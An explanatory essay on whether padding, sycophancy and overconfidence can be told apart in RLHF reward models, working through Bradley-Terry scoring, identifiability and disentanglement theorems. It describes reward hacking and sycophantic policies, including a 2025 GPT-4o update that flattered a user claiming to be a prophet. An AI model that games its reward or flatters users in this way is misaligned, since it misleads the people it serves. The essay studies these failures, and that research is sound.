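# When Can Distinct Misbehaviours Be Separated in a Learned Reward Signal?

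## What is a learned reward signal, and what would it mean to separate the faults in it?

A learned reward signal is a number that one machine-learning model assigns to another model's output, as an estimate of how well people would like that output. Developers of language models use these estimates because much of what they want from a response, such as tact or usefulness, can't be captured by a formula or checked automatically. They collect people's judgements of responses, fit a *reward model* to those judgements, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is now one of several training stages, and that where a program can verify an answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers can train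 on the result of that check instead.

A response may get its reward score for being correct, being long, telling the user what they hoped to hear, or some combination of these. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell which. Whether anyone can tell, and what else they would need to know, depends on how the score is produced.

### From choices to scores

A reward signal is learned from a set of choices, in which a labeller sees a prompt with two or more responses and marks the better one. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method much later work followed, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the choices were informative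 but noisy.

To turn noisy choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of a response being the labeller's choice depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A lead of 1 means 73%, a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

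loss = −log P(chosen response over rejected response)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are tied, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. The network condenses the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers.

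Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. The InstructGPT paper uses this freedom to shift its scores so that responses written by labellers average zero. The loss also has no term for the reason behind a choice. If one labeller picks a response because it is right and another picks the same response because it looks thorough, the training data will contain two identical records.

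### Training a policy on the scores

The developer then trains the language model, which in this setting bears the name *policy*, to raise its score. Training starts from a *reference policy*, usually a model that can already follow instructions, and a penalty discourages the new policy from moving far away from it. The policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy writes, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence. That last quantity is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one would rarely have written. The constant β sets the price of moving. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

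This problem has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For any two responses A and B to the same prompt, it follows that

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

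Two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the reference policy. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies, which is one reason to distrust ranking accuracy as a summary of a reward model's effect on training.

A policy is *reward hacking* when its score rises but it gets no better at what people wanted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out that a policy that hacks its reward has improved at what the reward model measures,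 even on new prompts, but the measure itself is flawed.

### Three faults and a running example

Suppose a user has a cold and asks how many days of antibiotics will clear it up. A correct and candid answer is that antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds, with a line or two on rest and when to see a doctor.

*Padding* is length that adds nothing. A padded answer gives the same advice as a short one, but puts a paragraph on the discovery of penicillin before it and repeats the advice afterwards. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, and stronger muscles become "muscular fortification through resistance training".

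*Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's mistake, such as saying "Good thinking, five days should do it" when five days is not enough. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement: the model endorses what users believe, want or think of themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or push back. By that definition, a model does nothing wrong when it agrees with a user who is right.

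*Overconfidence* is certainty beyond what the speaker's accuracy supports, as in "You will be well again by Thursday." Fein and colleagues use this idea to define how a sound reward model should rank answers to questions it can judge. A plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a plain wrong one. A reward model that scores a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one rewards overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reported in 2024 that the reward models in its study favoured high stated confidence regardless of the quality of the response.

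Verbosity, sycophancy and overconfidence all persist in current reward models, but some are harder to measure than others. A program can count words, but deciding which were unnecessary takes judgement. Detecting sycophancy requires knowing whether the user was wrong, and detecting overconfidence requires knowing how often claims made in that tone turn out to be true.

A small formula makes the difficulty exact. Let the reward be

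r = 2q + s + 0.5L

where q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, s is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise, and L is the length in hundreds of words. (Overconfidence stays out, to keep the arithmetic short.) Each term is a *component*, a part of the reward that depends on one kind of behaviour only. A correct, candid answer of 200 words scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. A wrong, sycophantic answer of 400 words scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The reward model puts the two level, and from the number 3 nobody can work out that one response earned it mostly by being right and the other mostly by being long.

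If the wrong answer is lengthened to 600 words, it scores 4, one more than the short correct answer. Suppose the reference policy writes the short correct answer twenty times as often as this long wrong one. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 7.4, so the correct answer is still about 2.7 times as likely. With β at 0.25, the factor is about 55, and the wrong answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the correct one. Lowering β without changing the reward therefore turns a mostly honest policy into a mostly flattering and long-winded one.

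A 400-word answer may be longer because it is padded or because it covers more of what the user needs, and the 0.5L term in this formula rewards both. Labellers often have good reason to prefer a fuller answer, so length carries some information about quality, and a developer cannot simply dismiss it.

### Four things that separation can mean

People who speak of separating the faults in a reward may have any of four things in mind.

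An analyst may want to split the score into a sum over named behaviours. The formula above already has that form, but a real reward model is a neural network, so the analyst has to fit the sum to its outputs. Lamparth and colleagues do this by regression. They choose measurable features such as length and stated confidence, fix a set of prompts and responses on which to test the reward model (the *audit distribution*), and find the weights with which the features best reproduce the scores. Whatever the features cannot reproduce goes into a remainder. The weights are unique as long as no feature is a combination of the others. But they depend on the list of features and the audit distribution as well as the reward model, so testing the same reward model on other responses can change them.

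A researcher might instead look inside the network for one feature of the hidden state that tracks length and another that tracks agreement. Fein and colleagues average the hidden states of many hedged answers and subtract the average for the same answers without the hedge. They treat the difference as a direction for hedging, which they can delete from every hidden state before the last layer computes the score. This method works for some biases but not for others, including sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation into training. The network recodes the hidden state in two parts and computes the reward from only the first, while training pushes it to remove anything that predicts the labellers' choices from the second. Length and sycophancy are both meant to go in the second part, so even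 if the method worked perfectly, it would not separate them from each other.

The object of interest may also be the reasons behind the labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of responses from a public dataset by 23 features and tested which of them predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the most predictive, and truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. But a feature that predicts a choice need not be the reason for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded about 42,000 exchanges from three datasets of human choices and found that labellers modestly favoured the more agreeable response. In the dataset where this preference was strongest, the chosen response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The preference was often largest where the user was right.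 They observe that if a dataset is full of users who are right, labellers may favour agreement for that good reason, and the reward model may still learn to favour agreement in general.

Most developers ultimately want to change one behaviour of the trained policy without changing its others. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with response length. They trained a small Llama model against a strong public reward model and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every hundred tokens (word fragments) in the response. Responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while holding steady on a multiple-choice test. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused these changes, not RLHF itself.

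Succeeding at one of these tasks does not ensure success at the others. In the length experiment, the experimenters wrote the penalty themselves and knew its exact weight, but this gave them no separate control over the policy. On a larger scale, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with weights it chooses, so it knows part of the total reward's composition in advance. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, trained with an added signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became markedly more sycophantic. Lambert relates an exchange in which it replied with admiration to a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but that together they probably weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping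 sycophancy in check.

Conversely, a developer can change a model's behaviour without separating the faults in its reward signal. Before OpenAI withdrew the update, it rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. OpenAI says this mitigated much of the harm.

Likewise, completing one of the other tasks does not complete the others. A weight of 0.5 on length could come from labellers who value detail or from hurried labellers who take length as a sign of effort, and the sum would be the same. A complete record of every labeller's reasons would not show whether the network stores agreement and correctness along separate directions or mixes them together. Advice about "disentangling" a reward is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of these separations is meant.

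### What more data can and cannot settle

An attempt at any of these separations can fail because there are too few data, or for a reason that more data of the same kind would not fix. Economists have long distinguished these two problems. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the distinction to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed reasoning as if one already knew the full probability distribution of the observations, which real samples only approach. A quantity is *identifiable* if knowing that distribution would determine it uniquely, which means that different values of the quantity must always produce different distributions. In practice we allow harmless exceptions, such as the constant that can be added to every Bradley-Terry score for a prompt. More observations reduce statistical problems, but Manski writes that identification problems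 can be addressed only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

The running example can show both. Suppose an analyst knows that the reward has the form aq + bs + cL but does not know the weights, and suppose labellers only ever compare the two responses from before (the correct, candid one of 200 words and the wrong, sycophantic one of 400). With more data, the analyst can determine how often labellers choose the correct response. The standard error of the estimate is about five percentage points after 100 choices and half a point after 10,000.

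Suppose the answer is 50%. Then the two scores are equal, so a + 2c = b + 4c, or a − b = 2c. The weights a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.5 satisfy this equation, and they reward sycophancy. The weights a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1 also satisfy it, but they punish sycophancy and reward length twice as much. Both sets give each response a score of 3. Collecting more choices between the same two responses would make the estimate of 50% more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the reward favours sycophancy. This is a *conflated reward*, meaning that the available evidence can't separate the contributions of the behaviours. A developer who added a penalty for sycophancy would correct a fault if the first set of weights were right, but would increase an existing penalty if the second were.

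A new kind of comparison resolves this, in which labellers choose between two wrong 400-word answers, one sycophantic and one candid. Everything except b cancels, so the sycophantic answer should win 73% of the time if b is 1 and 27% if b is −1. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly construct pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, because a plain correlation between a feature and a score can mix the effects of several features.

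A weaker assumption can also help. If the analyst assumes that labellers never punish length, so that c is zero or more, then a − b = 2c implies that a is at least as large as b. The reward signal then rewards sycophancy no more than correctness, which is a bound rather than an exact value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this situation partial identification, and argues that a bound from a credible assumption serves a decision-maker better than an exact figure from one that isn't credible. A developer deciding whether to ship a model may find this bound useful, though it does not rule out a large reward for both correctness and sycophancy.

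The example makes the analyst's task easier by assuming a list of the behaviours and a way to measure each one in every response. Someone who suspects a reward model of mixing faults may have no such list. Without labels for the separate parts of the reward signal or further assumptions, they cannot identify those parts even from unlimited data.

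## Can the parts be recovered without any labels for them?

Suppose the reward r is the sum of two components, a and b. For any function g of the prompt and response, a + g and b − g also add up to r for every response. An analyst who has only the scores, however many, therefore has no basis for preferring one split over the other.

In the running example, where r = 2q + s + 0.5L, an analyst might call 2q the reward for quality and s + 0.5L the reward for faults. The 200-word correct answer then earns 2 for quality and 1 for faults, and the 400-word sycophantic answer earns 0 and 3. If g equals s, the reward for quality becomes 2q + s and the reward for faults becomes 0.5L, so sycophancy now counts as quality. The correct answer still earns 2 and 1, the sycophantic answer earns 1 and 2, and both totals are still 3.

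Restricting what each component can depend on helps. If a can depend only on correctness and b only on length, and correctness and length vary freely, then g must be a function of correctness alone and also of length alone. It must therefore be a constant, so the split is unique apart from that constant. But an analyst without measurements of correctness and length would have to discover these properties from the responses themselves.

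### Turning the axes

Access to the responses seems to help separate the misbehaviours, since padding and sycophancy leave traces in the text. Researchers who study this problem assume that each observation x (here, a response) is an unknown function of a few hidden *factors* z. They look for a *disentangled representation*, a description of x in which each coordinate varies with one factor. The learning is *unsupervised* if the analyst sees only the observations, not the factors' values.

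Suppose there are two factors, correctness z1 and sycophancy z2. They are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the reward be r = 2z1 + z2. Now measure the same responses along two new axes, at 45 degrees to the old ones:

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

On a plot of z1 against z2, the responses form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. The new coordinates therefore have the same distribution as the old ones. Each has variance 1, their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for variables of this kind zero covariance means independence. Substituting them into the reward gives

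r = (3u1 + u2)/√2

Every response has the same score under both descriptions, so an analyst who sees only responses and scores has no reason to prefer the z description to the u description. But the two descriptions divide the variance in the reward differently. Correctness accounts for 80% of it in the z description, while u1, which is high for answers that are both correct and sycophantic, accounts for 90% in the u description.

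A developer who acted on this mistake could make the reward worse. Suppose they find the u description, decide that u2 is a fault and delete it from the reward. The remaining reward is 3u1/√2, which equals 1.5z1 + 1.5z2. Deleting u2 has raised the weight on sycophancy from 1 to 1.5 and lowered the weight on correctness from 2 to 1.5.

The 45-degree angle is arbitrary. If the analyst turns the axes by about 27 degrees, one axis points exactly along the direction in which the reward rises fastest. The reward is then √5 times a single factor and appears to have no parts to separate.

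Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. It arises in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains it by counting. Means and covariances completely determine a normal distribution. With n measured variables there are about n²/2 distinct covariances, which is too few to determine the n² unknown entries of the matrix that mixes n factors into those variables.

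### Beyond the bell curve

Real properties of responses rarely follow a bell curve, so the cloud they form usually isn't round and looks different from different angles. This helps only if the analyst also knows something about the function that turns factors into responses. The statistician Georges Darmois showed why in the early 1950s.

Applied to length and agreement, his construction keeps length as the first factor. The second factor is each response's rank for agreement among responses of the same length, so a response more agreeable than 80% of them gets 0.8. The ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every length, so rank is independent of length. Length and rank together also determine how agreeable the response was, so no information is lost. But the same method would have produced an independent second factor if the analyst had started from agreement, or from length plus agreement.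 *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any measured variable could pass for one of the true factors.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent factors behind a set of measurements. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; full version 1999) generalised an earlier construction in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*. They proved that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and showed how to build whole families of them.

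*On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) works through one of the 1999 examples. Two independent factors spread points evenly over a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Points more than 0.9 from the centre stay where they are. Every other point rotates about the centre, by a larger angle the further inside that circle it lies. With the settings plotted in the paper, a point halfway from the centre to the circle turns by about 93 degrees, so a difference in the first factor becomes almost entirely a difference in the second. Rotating rings about their centre doesn't crowd or thin out the points, so the twisted square is as evenly filled as the original and its two coordinates are just as independent. The paper used this example to refute a 2021 theorem that was meant to guarantee that factors could be identified without labels.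 An assumption has since been added to the theorem.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave the result the form in which machine-learning researchers now usually cite it. Take d > 1 factors whose joint density is a product of separate densities, p(z) = p(z1) × … × p(zd). Their Theorem 1 states that infinitely many one-to-one functions f map the set of possible values of z onto itself so that

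∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u, and

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u in that set.

The condition on the derivatives means that changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The condition on the probabilities means that the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.

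The proof reduces every case to the rotation of a round cloud. Convert each factor to its percentile (call this step g), and each percentile to the value that a standard normal variable has at that percentile (h). Then rotate the result with a matrix A that has no zero entries, so that every new coordinate draws on every old one. The rotated values are again independent standard normals. Convert them back to percentiles, and the percentiles back to the original scales:

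f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u))))

Each suitable matrix A yields a different f, and there are infinitely many such matrices.

An answer at the 90th percentile for padding and the 50th for sycophancy scores 1.28 and 0 on the normal scale. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, as before, both its coordinates are 0.91, which corresponds to the 82nd percentile. Raising its sycophancy to the 90th percentile without changing its padding moves both coordinates, one to the 97th percentile and the other to the 50th.

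If we replace z by f(z), and the unknown function that produces responses first undoes f, every response has the same probability as before. A representation that tracks each z factor separately must mix the f(z) factors, and the analyst has no evidence about which set is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

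### An experiment with 12,000 models

A learning method may happen to favour the right answer in practice, which a theorem about what is possible in general can't rule out. Locatello and colleagues therefore also ran a large experiment. They used seven data sets of images, rather than text, whose makers had generated each picture from known factors such as shape, size and position. The researchers withheld these factors from the learning methods but could use them afterwards to grade the results.

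All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another reconstructs the image from that list. Each method adds a penalty meant to disentangle the numbers, for instance by discouraging dependence between them. The researchers trained every method on every data set at six penalty strengths, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. They graded the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

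On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the grades. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Some runs separated the factors well, but they were hard to identify without labels. Quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the grades. Settings that had done best on one data set did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. The penalties mostly removed correlations from the randomly sampled codes that the networks use in training, as intended. But in most methods the average codes, which people use as the representation, stayed correlated.

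These were simple pictures whose factors varied independently by design, so the conditions were easier than any collection of chatbot responses would offer. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusion. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) reports that a few labelled examples are enough to pick out the good runs reliably, so the obstacle was more a lack of labels than a lack of good models.

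### The linear exception

The impossibility result has an important exception. When two loudspeakers play different music in a room, two microphones in different places each record a weighted sum of the two signals. The recordings alone are enough to recover both signals, even if the weights are unknown, as long as the signals are independent and at most one of them has a normal distribution.

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a full proof of the general theorem, which Pierre Comon published in 1994. Let x = Az, where A is an invertible matrix and the entries of z, the sources, are independent and non-constant, with at most one normally distributed. Then any other way of writing x as an invertible linear mixture of independent, non-constant sources uses the same sources, apart from their order, scale, sign and a constant shift.

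The bell curve is the exception, as an example with two faults shows. Each fault is either present (+1) or absent (−1), with equal chances. After the same 45-degree turn of the axes as before, u1 and u2 each take the values −√2, 0 and √2. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because u2 is √2 or −√2 when u1 is 0, and is 0 otherwise. An analyst who looks for independent factors can therefore reject the turned axes. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the usual method of finding the right ones. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves, so the method searches for the directions in which the data look least like a bell curve.

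Locatello and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this. Unless the factors are normally distributed, the function f in their proof has to stretch and squeeze the scales as well as rotate, so the alternative description needs a nonlinear function to produce the same observations. An analyst who knows that the true function is linear can rule out that description. Without that knowledge, looking for directions whose distributions are far from normal doesn't help. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out that stretching and squeezing each factor's scale separately can give the factor any distribution, including a normal one.

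Even when linear ICA works, it returns unlabelled factors in arbitrary order and with arbitrary signs. The analyst still has to read responses to find out which factor is padding and whether a high value means more padding or less.

The theorem also requires as many measured mixtures as there are sources, and a single reward score provides only one. A reward model's hidden state provides thousands of measurements, and researchers search it for linear features, often with sparse dictionaries, which are close relatives of ICA. The guarantee still depends on the sources being independent.

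### Faults that occur together

Faults in responses often aren't independent. Praising a user's mistaken plan adds words, so sycophantic answers may tend to be longer. An answer that agrees with a false claim may sound more confident than it should.

Suppose padding and sycophancy each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.6 and 0.4. If padding and sycophancy are jointly normal, the sum and difference are also independent. A method that must return independent factors can then return these two, which measure how bad an answer is overall and whether it is more padded than sycophantic. It can't return padding and sycophancy themselves, because they are correlated.

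*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. When the true factors are dependent, a model that assumes independent factors can match the distribution of the data only if its coordinates mix the true factors. The right answer therefore fits less well than the wrong ones, which is worse than the situation in Theorem 1, where the factors are independent and the right answer is one of many that fit equally well.

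They tested how much this matters on 4,260 models, again trained on images. In one data set, they made an object's size and viewing angle rise together, then scored how hard each pair of factors was to tell apart in the learned codes. Size and angle scored 0.38 at the strongest correlation, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs, and 0.08 with no correlation. In the model they examined most closely, one coordinate followed the two factors as they rose together and another followed small departures from that pattern, much like the sum and difference above. The effect was smaller on two other data sets (0.17 against 0.13 on one of them). Using a hundred labelled images reduced the 0.38 score to 0.17.

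*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even when every factor has a label, no method can store correlated factors in statistically independent parts of a representation, and that pushing a model to do so lowers its performance. A developer who believes that two faults tend to occur together should therefore be wary of any method that treats statistical independence as proof of separation.

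### What structure can add

Theorem 1 guarantees that, however observations are produced from independent factors, some wrong descriptions fit them as well as the right one. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors, but the theorem doesn't cover them. A learner won't necessarily choose a wrong description, and in a particular domain the wrong ones may look contrived.

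Sparsity is one kind of structure an analyst could use. Suppose padding affects only the number of repeated phrases in a response, and sycophancy affects only the number of compliments. Each measurement then depends on just one of the original factors, but on both of the rotated factors. An analyst with good reason to think that every factor affects only a few measurements can therefore reject the rotated description. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* uses this idea to prove identifiability results for nonlinear mixtures without any labels, and extends it to linear mixtures of normal sources, where the ambiguity from rotation had seemed unavoidable.

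Whether responses have this kind of structure has to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt it. Sycophancy can change an answer's opening sentence, tone and length, as well as which facts it includes. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that ruling out the known counterexamples is necessary for identifiability but doesn't prove it, because there may be others. They apply this warning to their own earlier paper, *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), whose restrictions on the mixing function exclude several of the standard counterexamples.

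### Why one score is too little supervision

The theorem also assumes that the analyst has no supervision, but a reward is a kind of supervision, because it gives each response a number that depends on the factors. In the rotation example, the analyst had this number but couldn't use it to choose between the two descriptions, because both reproduced it.

Suppose the analyst knows even more, namely that the reward is exactly twice one factor plus once the other. The original factors satisfy this. So do

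v1 = 0.6z1 + 0.8z2 and v2 = 0.8z1 − 0.6z2

which are also independent standard normals, and for which 2v1 + v2 = 2z1 + z2. The factor with the double weight was correctness in the original description. In the new one it is a blend with more sycophancy in it than correctness.

With two normal factors and known weights, that is the only wrong answer left. With three, there is a continuous range of wrong answers, because rotating the factors around the direction in which the reward rises leaves the reward unchanged. In general, d factors can be rotated in d(d − 1)/2 independent ways, and a score with known weights rules out only d − 1 of them. For ten factors, 36 of the 45 remain.

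More scores with different weights would remove more of the ambiguity. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) studies labels formed this way, as weighted sums of independent, non-normal factors plus noise. It proves that an analyst can recover the factors up to order and scale if there are as many labels as factors and no label is redundant. A network that predicts all the labels must have computed the factors or a linear mixture of them, and linear ICA can then undo the mixture.

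In simulations with 16, 24 and 50 factors, this two-step method recovered numerical factors from numerical labels better than the alternatives did, even with half as many labels as factors. With yes-or-no labels, which are closer to a labeller's choice between two responses, the gains were smaller, and they disappeared with 50 factors.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove that a single label can be enough, under conditions they acknowledge are strong. All the factors must have the same distribution once each is multiplied by its weight in the label. The log-density of that distribution must be a polynomial whose degree grows at least in proportion to the number of factors, and the functions the learner may consider are further restricted. For a reward signal, the contributions of padding and sycophancy to the score would need to have identical distributions. That is hard to believe, because almost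 any answer can contain padding, while an answer can be sycophantic only if the user has given it something to agree with.

A reward also differs from the labels that many other identifiability theorems rely on. Knowing the value of such a label makes the factors independent of one another, whereas knowing a reward can make independent factors dependent. In the running example, a wrong answer that scores 3 must be at least 400 words long, and if it is also candid, it must be 600 words long.

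## What do pairwise choices reveal about the reasons behind them?

In the rotation examples, the analyst knew the exact score of every response. A choice between two responses carries less information than their scores would, and how much less depends on who is choosing.

### One judge with one standard

The most favourable case is a single judge who applies one standard and chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If this judge picks response A over response B with probability P, then

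r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(P / (1 − P))

so enough choices fix every gap between responses to the same prompt x. They leave open only the constant mentioned earlier, here called c(x), which can take a different value for each prompt.

The constant doesn't affect policy training, which depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt, but it distorts comparisons of raw scores across prompts. Suppose c is 0 for short factual questions and 3 for essay requests. Essays are longer, so scores rise with length across the dataset, even if the judge never cared about length. An analyst who regresses raw scores on length will wrongly conclude that the judge prefers longer responses. Subtracting each prompt's average score first removes the problem. A rule such as "keep every training example that scores above 2" would also favour essays because of the constant.

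Pairwise choices can also leave reward differences undetermined within a single prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. If judges compared padded answers only with padded answers, and concise ones only with concise ones, the data would not determine the constant difference between the two groups, which is the reward for padding. A neural network would still produce a value for it, but that value would come from how the network generalises.

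*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out such ambiguities for agents that act in steps and collect a reward at each step. The paper puts two reward functions in the same class if both would generate the same data, even in unlimited amounts. The ambiguity doesn't matter for a particular use of the reward if every function in the class gives the same result. When a judge compares complete sequences of steps with Bradley-Terry noise, two kinds of change to the reward leave the data the same. One moves reward between steps in a way that shifts every sequence's total by the same constant. The other changes the reward for steps that can never occur. The constant must be the same for every sequence because this judge may compare sequences with different starting points, whereas people who label chatbot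 responses normally compare answers to a single prompt.

This ambiguity does not matter for finding the best policy in the same environment. It may matter in a new environment, because steps that were impossible before can become possible, and the data do not constrain their rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is worse for rewards inferred from watching an agent behave. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, such data can leave its expected reward completely undetermined. The closest equivalent for a language model is when the trained policy writes responses unlike any that the judge compared.

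A judge who never errs and prefers A to B and B to C makes the same choices whether the scores are 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. If the judge errs more often on close calls, the error rate reveals the size of the gaps. Skalse and colleagues find that, for almost every data source they study, the remaining ambiguity about the reward doesn't change which policy is best. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only an order.

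This advantage depends on knowing how noisy the judge is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise level q vary with the prompt, so that the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap divided by q(x). Choices then determine only that ratio. If q is 2 on medical prompts and 1 elsewhere, a 73% preference on a medical prompt means a reward gap of about 2, while the same preference elsewhere means a gap of about 1. A developer who assumes q is 1 everywhere will estimate half the true gap on medical prompts, and the policy will behave there as if β were twice as large.

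The judge may also have habits. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of choosing A over B are

attention × (v(A) − v(B)) + default

where v is the value the judge would assign after careful thought and the default is a pull towards one response that has nothing to do with v. If attention and defaults can differ from pair to pair, any values at all fit the data. Suppose a judge picks a 400-word answer over a 200-word one 73% of the time, so that the log-odds are 1. Perhaps the judge attends fully, has no default and values the long answer more by 1. Or perhaps the judge values the short answer more by 2, pays half attention and has a default of 2 towards length, since 0.5 × (−2) + 2 is also 1. In the first case length belongs in the reward. In the second it is a fault that got in through hurried labelling, and more votes of the same kind won't tell the developer which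 case holds.

### Many judges in one dataset

Most preference data come from many people, who sometimes have different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Its opening example is a chatbot for college applicants, where the hidden context is family income. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to avoid the subject, which helps the majority slightly and harms the poorer students a great deal.

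They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such data ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. For a set of n responses,

Borda count of a = (1/n) × the sum over all b of P(a chosen over b)

with a response counting as a tie against itself. The reason is short. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, training stops improving the fit when each response's predicted win rate equals its observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the observed win rates.

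Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and there are three responses: H complies in full, M gives partial help and S refuses. In 60% of the labels, the judge ranked the responses by helpfulness, with H over M over S. In the other 40%, the judge ranked them by harmlessness, in the reverse order. In each pair, the more helpful response then wins 60% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.57 for H, 0.50 for M and 0.43 for S, and the fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. With β at 0.1, this small gap between H and S is enough for training to multiply the odds of H against S by about 230.

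H's score doesn't depend on how harmful it is, as long as the harmlessness judges rank it last. Suppose the helpfulness judges value H, M and S at 2, 1 and 0, and the harmlessness judges value them at −h, −1 and 0. Weighted by each group's share of the labels, the average value is 1.2 − 0.4h for H, 0.2 for M and 0 for S. H is therefore the best response on average when h = 2, but by far the worst when h = 10, at −2.8. The harmlessness judges rank H last in both cases, so the data are identical and H gets the top score. If the developer had bought 60% of the labels for harmlessness instead, S would have got the top score for either value of h.

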